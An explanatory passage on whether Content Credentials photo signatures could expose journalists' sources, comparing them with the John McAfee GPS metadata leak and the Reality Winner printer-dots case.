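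There appears to be no published case of Content Credentials exposing anyone. The filmmaker, the reporter and the human rights group are all fictional. The lack of cases is only modest reassurance, because the Pixel 10, which signs ordinary photos as well as AI edits, came out only in 2025, and many websites still strip out the records. A government that found a source this way would also have good reason to keep it secret.

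Older kinds of metadata have exposed people. In December 2012, the magazine Vice published a photo of the software entrepreneur John McAfee, who was hiding from the Belizean police. The phone that took the picture had stored its GPS position in the file, and readers soon worked out that McAfee was in Guatemala. A Content Credential can hold the same kind of location data, and its signature would make the location harder to deny.

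The case of Reality Winner, a US intelligence contractor, is a closer parallel to device signatures. In 2017, the news site The Intercept published a secret document that Winner had leaked. The copy carried tiny yellow dots that some colour printers add to every page, from which outside researchers read the printer's serial number and the date. According to the FBI's affidavit, investigators checked the intelligence agency's own records and found that six people had printed the document. Of those six, only Winner had been in e-mail contact with the news site from a work computer. Many people nevertheless concluded that the dots had given her away.
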